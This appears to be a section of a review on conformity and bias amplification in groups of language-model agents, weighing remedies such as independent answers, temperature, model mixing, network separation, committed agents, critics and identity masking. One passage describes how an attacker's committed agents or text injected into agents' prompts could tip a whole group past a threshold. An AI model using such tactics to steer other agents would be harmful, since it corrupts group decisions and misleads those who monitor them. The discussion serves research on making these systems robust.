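Independent answers are more useful if someone collects them without a discussion among the agents. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. In one arrangement, several judges gave verdicts separately, and another model, the meta-judge, either picked the best verdict or wrote a new one. The researchers then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, or added a line saying that most people preferred one of them, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Meta-judges that picked a verdict were about as consistent as a single judge, and those that wrote a new one were more consistent. This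 arrangement takes several model calls instead of one, and the final decision depends on one model's leanings. A developer who wants to know how opinions vary can avoid relying on one model's decision by reporting all the separate answers.

Developers can also limit how many peers each agent sees. If each visible peer adds 0.2 to the pull in Okawa's formula, then with the slight leaning used earlier, cutting ten peers to five would move the end point from 98/2 to 75/25. In Okawa's test with the symbols O and I, showing agents fewer of the others' answers weakened the final agreement. But participants beyond the fifth barely affected the models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, so going from ten to five may have much less effect than the formula predicts. In the naming game, limiting agents to four partners rarely changed which word won.

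Okawa also let agents see how confident the others were. In a chart caption, Okawa reports that this reduced conformity, but in the main text that it increased conformity, and the appendix does not resolve the contradiction. Okawa also writes that all four design changes in that chart reduced agreement, yet one of them was an instruction to please the other agents, which should increase agreement according to the formula. Until someone repeats the test, its results are not a good reason to show or hide confidence.

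### Adding randomness

A higher sampling temperature weakens agreement because agents sometimes give an answer other than their most likely one. Raising *top-p* has a similar effect because it lets in less likely words. This setting limits a model to the smallest set of its most likely words whose probabilities add up to p.

High temperatures did not help Okawa's groups with a one-round memory, however. Okawa also tried giving agents within each of these groups different temperatures. Performance in the table is either the portfolio's return above the market, presumably in percentage points, or the rate of agreement with human judges.

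| Task | Temperatures | Bias (maximum 1) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | All 1.5 | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 1.52 ± 0.11 |
| Investment | 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 0.898 ± 0.010 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging | All 1.5 | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.869 ± 0.010 |
| Judging | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.876 ± 0.003 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four changes are in the hoped-for direction, but they are tiny. If the margins are standard errors, as in Okawa's charts, the largest change is about 1.5 standard errors and the other three are about 0.5, so chance could easily explain them. Group size may also have differed, since the mixed investment groups had six agents and Okawa's earlier investment groups had ten.

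The formula gives little reason to expect more. Okawa argues that averaging agents with different temperatures smooths the group's response. But with temperatures as close as 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the average response differs from the response at 1.5 by less than 0.001 in any one round. Testing the idea would need a much wider spread, such as half the agents at 0.2 and half at 1.5.

Randomness also keeps minority answers visible without protecting reasoned dissent. If 20% of agents give answer B in every round because the temperature is high, different agents give it each time and none has a reason for it. A persona with a real objection to a tariff is as likely to drop it by chance as another agent is to pick it up. Slocum and colleagues found that very high temperatures can also garble the text.

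### Mixing models

Okawa also ran groups of three agents at a temperature of 1.2. Some groups had three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3), and others had one agent of each. Okawa again pushed the agents toward one option or the other by varying amounts. On average, the single-model groups ended between 15/85 and 75/25 (−0.7 to 0.5 on the formula's scale), and the mixed groups ended between 25/75 and 60/40 (−0.5 to 0.2).

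Li and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding from their scenarios about choosing between people that model diversity is no solution. They combined DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini in four of their fully connected units in a row. The relative Gini coefficient, which measures how much more lopsided the answers became, was 1.44 at the end, compared with 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

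Both results are roughly what averaging would produce. Okawa's measure has a direction, so a model that leans toward A and one that leans toward B partly cancel out, and the mixture ends nearer the middle. The comparison also favours the mixture a little, because the wider range covers three kinds of group, and their average would normally fall inside it.

The Gini coefficient rises whenever an answer becomes more lopsided, whichever candidate benefits, so averaging two increases still gives an increase. In Li and colleagues' basic chain, the first agent's gap between the most and least favoured candidates was 40 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. As a rough calculation, if a mixed team started halfway between, at 27.5 points, and each half grew as it would alone, the average gap would reach about 39 points, or 1.43 times its starting size. That is surprisingly close to the reported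 figure. The match is partly luck, since the starting gaps come from a different layout, but it suggests that mixing the two models neither removed the amplification nor added to it.

Mixing models should therefore help most when they disagree, and Okawa's formula indicates how much they have to disagree. Suppose that in a large group with a pull of 2, half the agents run on a model that favours A and half on one that favours B equally strongly. An even split lasts only if each model picks its favourite at least about 85% of the time when alone. At 73%, a small chance lead grows until about 96% of the whole group gives the same answer. At 88%, the split lasts because neither half is swayed enough for such a lead to grow.

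Models from different companies may not differ much, given how often they recommended the same action in Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas. A developer would have to measure the models' leanings on the specific question before counting on those leanings to cancel out. Mixing models also means using some that are weaker or more expensive than the best one available for the task.

### Separating agents into communities

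Cau and colleagues built their networks with a homophily setting, h. At 0, agents are linked only to agents with the opposite starting opinion, at 0.5 there is no preference, and at 1 they are linked only to agents with the same starting opinion. They combined five levels of h with starting splits of 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10. The smaller group always held the positive view, that the ship is the same ship.

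For Llama agents who did not see a list of their neighbours' opinions, the results were as follows.

| Starting split (disagree/agree) | Opposites linked (h = 0) | In between (h = 0.5 or 0.75) | Like linked with like (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Quick move toward mild agreement | Slower and less predictable move toward agreement | Extremes fade slowly and several opinions coexist |
| 70/30 | Agreement becomes most common | Initial majority shrinks and several opinions coexist | Both camps largely survive |
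| 90/10 | Agreement becomes most common | Most agents stay on the disagreeing side | Majority dominates and the minority stays small |

Separation preserved the minority opinion but also kept it small. In the 90/10 network with h at 1, the ten agents who thought the ship was the same had almost no contact with anyone who disagreed. If such a group votes or writes a summary, only a tenth of its agents will support the minority view, and no one else will have heard the reasons for it. Mistakes also last longer in separate communities because agents there rarely hear opposing views.

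The minority opinion did surprisingly well when agents were linked to others who disagreed with them. The structure of the network partly explains this. When 90 agents are linked only to the 10 who disagree with them, each of the 90 sees only the minority opinion among its neighbours, so an opinion held by 10% of the group looks like a consensus to most agents.

That explanation must be incomplete, because when Llama agents also saw their neighbours' opinions, agreement became dominant from a 90/10 start even at h = 0.75, where most agents' neighbours disagreed at first. Llama probably tends to agree with a statement regardless of who holds that view. The minority always held the positive opinion, so the experiment cannot separate the minority's persuasiveness from this tendency. Giving the positive opinion to the majority instead would separate the two, and I expect the minority would then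 do much worse.

The networks with h at 1 may not have been completely separate. In the paper's algorithm, two agents with identical opinions never change them, so two fully separate camps that each started out unanimous could not have moved. Llama's camps did move, so a few links between them probably remained, perhaps from the small connected network that the construction method starts with. If so, a few links are enough for opinions to spread between the camps. Cau and colleagues also used only one network per level of h, one topic and two small models, so the table is better read as a list of possible outcomes than as a guide to the best level of separation.

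### Agents that never yield

An opinion is most likely to survive in a group when some agents hold it and never change it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how such agents affect the others in the naming game. They started with groups that had already settled on one of two words, so every agent's memory contained only that word. They then added committed agents, which always used the other word.

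The whole group switched to the new word once the number of committed agents passed a threshold. Below it, the committed agents used their word and most others kept the old one. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

The threshold also depended on the word. It took more committed agents to overturn the word that groups of that model tend to choose than to introduce it. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured word even without committed agents. A stubborn minority therefore has more influence when it promotes an opinion the model already favours than when it defends one the model disfavours.

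Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, studied opinions rather than words. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2 discussed four policies for ten rounds and rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents were fixed at 2. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one point per round. Each agent saw the opinions and reasons of all the others.

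For comparison, the researchers used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which has the same form as the earlier formula for AI-edited posts, but without the edits. Each agent mixes its original opinion, given weight s, with the average of the others' current opinions. The researchers set s to 1 for the fixed agents and 0.5 for the rest. The table shows how far the agents that weren't fixed moved toward agreement.

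| Topic | No fixed agents | Ten fixed agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen model | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The raw shifts of 1.49 to 1.92 are three to four times the model's 0.47. But on three topics the agents drifted a long way toward agreement even without fixed agents. Subtracting that drift leaves shifts of 1.13 to 1.47, compared with 0.52 for the model, or a little over two to nearly three times as much. The subtraction may slightly understate the fixed agents' effect, because agents that would have drifted upward anyway have less room left to move. A smaller minority had less effect. With two fixed agents, the shift on climate change was 0.61, less than with none.

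Berjawi and colleagues conclude that exchanging language makes a group more open to minority influence than numerical models predict. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the result depends on the value they chose for s. With s at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the formula gives a shift of about 1.25 after ten rounds, in line with the language models. With s at 0, it gives 1.80, more than any of the four differences.

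A low value of s may also be fairer. When s is 0.5, the formula keeps pulling each agent back toward its original opinion. Nothing did this in the experiment, because the prompt reminded each agent of its previous opinion but not its original one. The researchers' baseline may also differ from their description, since with equal weights and a starting average of zero, the formula at s = 0.5 gives a shift of 0.34, not 0.47.

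Still, the experiment shows that when a few agents never change their position and the rest keep adjusting to one another, the group tends to end up at the position of the few. However, the 40 other agents started out moderate and divided, which made them easier to move than a majority that already agreed on the opposite view. The fixed agents also always favoured the policy, and the model drifted in that direction by itself on three of the topics.

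The agents' written justifications also grew more similar to those of the fixed agents as the number of fixed agents rose. Berjawi and colleagues report that this happened even where ratings had moved only moderately. Text similarity and rating distance are measured on different scales, so it is hard to say whether the justifications or the ratings converged more. But someone who monitors a group only by reading its discussion could easily overestimate how much its members agree.

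### Protecting dissent and permitting manipulation

Committed agents protect a rare opinion because they ignore what the others say, and an attacker's agents would succeed for the same reason. In the parking example, an agent instructed to keep mentioning the missing phone signal near the hospital would raise that objection in every round of discussion. An agent instructed to insist that the signal is fine would be just as persistent, so to the other agents both would look like participants who never change their answer.

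Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest that tipping points could help establish beneficial norms, but warn that someone could also exploit them for social control, for example by injecting text into agents' prompts.

A developer could in principle keep a view present without imposing it by keeping the number of committed agents below the threshold, since the two words in the naming game coexisted there. But the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, so no number is safe for every group. One committed agent in 48 would be harmless in one group but take over another. The developer would have to find the threshold for the particular model, question and direction, and find it again after changing the model.

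Committed agents are safer to use when the system reports every opinion with the reasons for it, instead of waiting for the group to agree. A committed agent can then preserve its opinion without having to convert the others. Someone still has to decide which opinions get a committed agent and check that real people hold them.

### Critics, reflection and masked identities

Assigning an agent to disagree made one judge less consistent in tests by Ma and colleagues, although it looks like a way to get the benefits of a committed minority without choosing its opinion. They paired the judge, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with a critic encouraged to reach a different verdict. Without a critic, the judge gave the same verdict 77% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in a standard test. After one exchange with a critic, the rate fell to between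 59% and 75%, depending on the critic's model, and two more exchanges changed little. When the researchers instead added a line saying that most people preferred one answer, the judge kept its verdict 73% of the time without a critic and 64% to 72% of the time with one.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias, but it may be instability instead. Their measure counts any change of verdict, including random ones, and a critic who objects to everything gives the judge more chances to change its verdict. Repeating the same debate unchanged would show how much of the drop is unrelated to order or popularity. A critic who opposes whatever the judge says also does not represent any particular minority. Li and colleagues propose contrarian agents as a remedy for their own agent teams but have not tested them.

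Adding a member without the bias worked better. Ma and colleagues used PINE, which changes how a model handles the position of text so that the order of the answers cannot affect its verdict. With a PINE agent in the debate, consistency improved as the rounds went on, but meta-judges benefited little. PINE also requires access to a model's internals and removes only this bias. Nobody has a comparable method for producing an agent without political or cultural leanings.

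To reduce gender stereotypes, Borah and Mihalcea had agents reflect on their proposals using worked examples, and also trained models on biased and unbiased divisions of tasks. Both methods reduced bias, and combining them worked best. Without the training, the benefit of reflection may not last, since in Li and colleagues' chains it faded with the next agent. Both methods also require a known right answer, in this case an even division of tasks between men and women, which doesn't exist for an opinion about tariffs.

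In *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) hide the information that triggers the stereotype. Suppose a question asks whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable with a phone, and the text does not say. One agent replaces the two people with neutral symbols. In a second version of the method, another agent then describes both people in positive terms chosen to offset the stereotype. The last agent answers the edited question without seeing any instructions about fairness.

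With GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, masking cut the bias score on a set of test questions by up to 87.7%, while accuracy fell by at most 6.8%. Telling the models to avoid bias reduced accuracy much more. Across five such prompts, Llama's bias fell by 65% on average and its accuracy by 37%. Ordinary debate slightly increased bias. Masking used about 5.5 times as much computation as having one model reason step by step, and debate among three agents used 12.9 times as much.

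Masking suits decisions in which a person's group should not matter, such as most hiring. It does not address the pull of the majority, because the agents work in sequence on one answer and never compare opinions. It would also defeat the purpose of a group meant to represent different people. A prompt that hides that a persona is an Indian Muslim or a retired miner gives the model less basis for expressing views that are more common among such people.

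### What each measure offers and costs

| Measure | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide averages and tallies | Film ratings stayed mixed; Cau and colleagues found that Gemma agents kept a 90/10 split, but Llama agents did not | Agents cannot correct one another |
| Collect independent answers | Proposals in Borah and Mihalcea's groups were less stereotyped before discussion than after; Ma and colleagues' meta-judges were at least as consistent as single judges | More model calls; a meta-judge adds its own leaning |
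| Show fewer peers | Okawa found weaker agreement; sparse naming-game groups still nearly always chose the same word | Less information for each agent |
| Raise or mix temperatures | Okawa found less agreement at high temperatures, but changes from mixing them were within chance | Random answers, and broken text at the extreme |
| Mix models | Okawa's outcomes moved toward the middle; Li and colleagues' mixed team still became more lopsided | Weaker or dearer models; helps only if leanings oppose each other |
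| Separate communities | Minority opinions survived among Cau and colleagues' Llama agents but stayed small | Isolation, and errors that last longer |
| Add committed agents | Flint Ashery and colleagues found thresholds from 2% to 67%; Berjawi and colleagues' ten fixed agents moved the rest by 1.13 to 1.47 points after subtracting drift | Open to manipulation; thresholds need testing for each model and question |
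| Assign a critic | Ma and colleagues' judges became less consistent | Extra rounds, and no particular minority represented |
| Add a debiased member | Debates became more consistent in Ma and colleagues' tests | Needs access to the model's internals; covers only the order of answers |
| Reflect and retrain | Borah and Mihalcea reduced gender stereotypes | Needs an agreed right answer |
| Mask identities | Xu and colleagues cut bias by up to 87.7% | Up to 6.8% less accuracy, 5.5 times the expense, and lost context |
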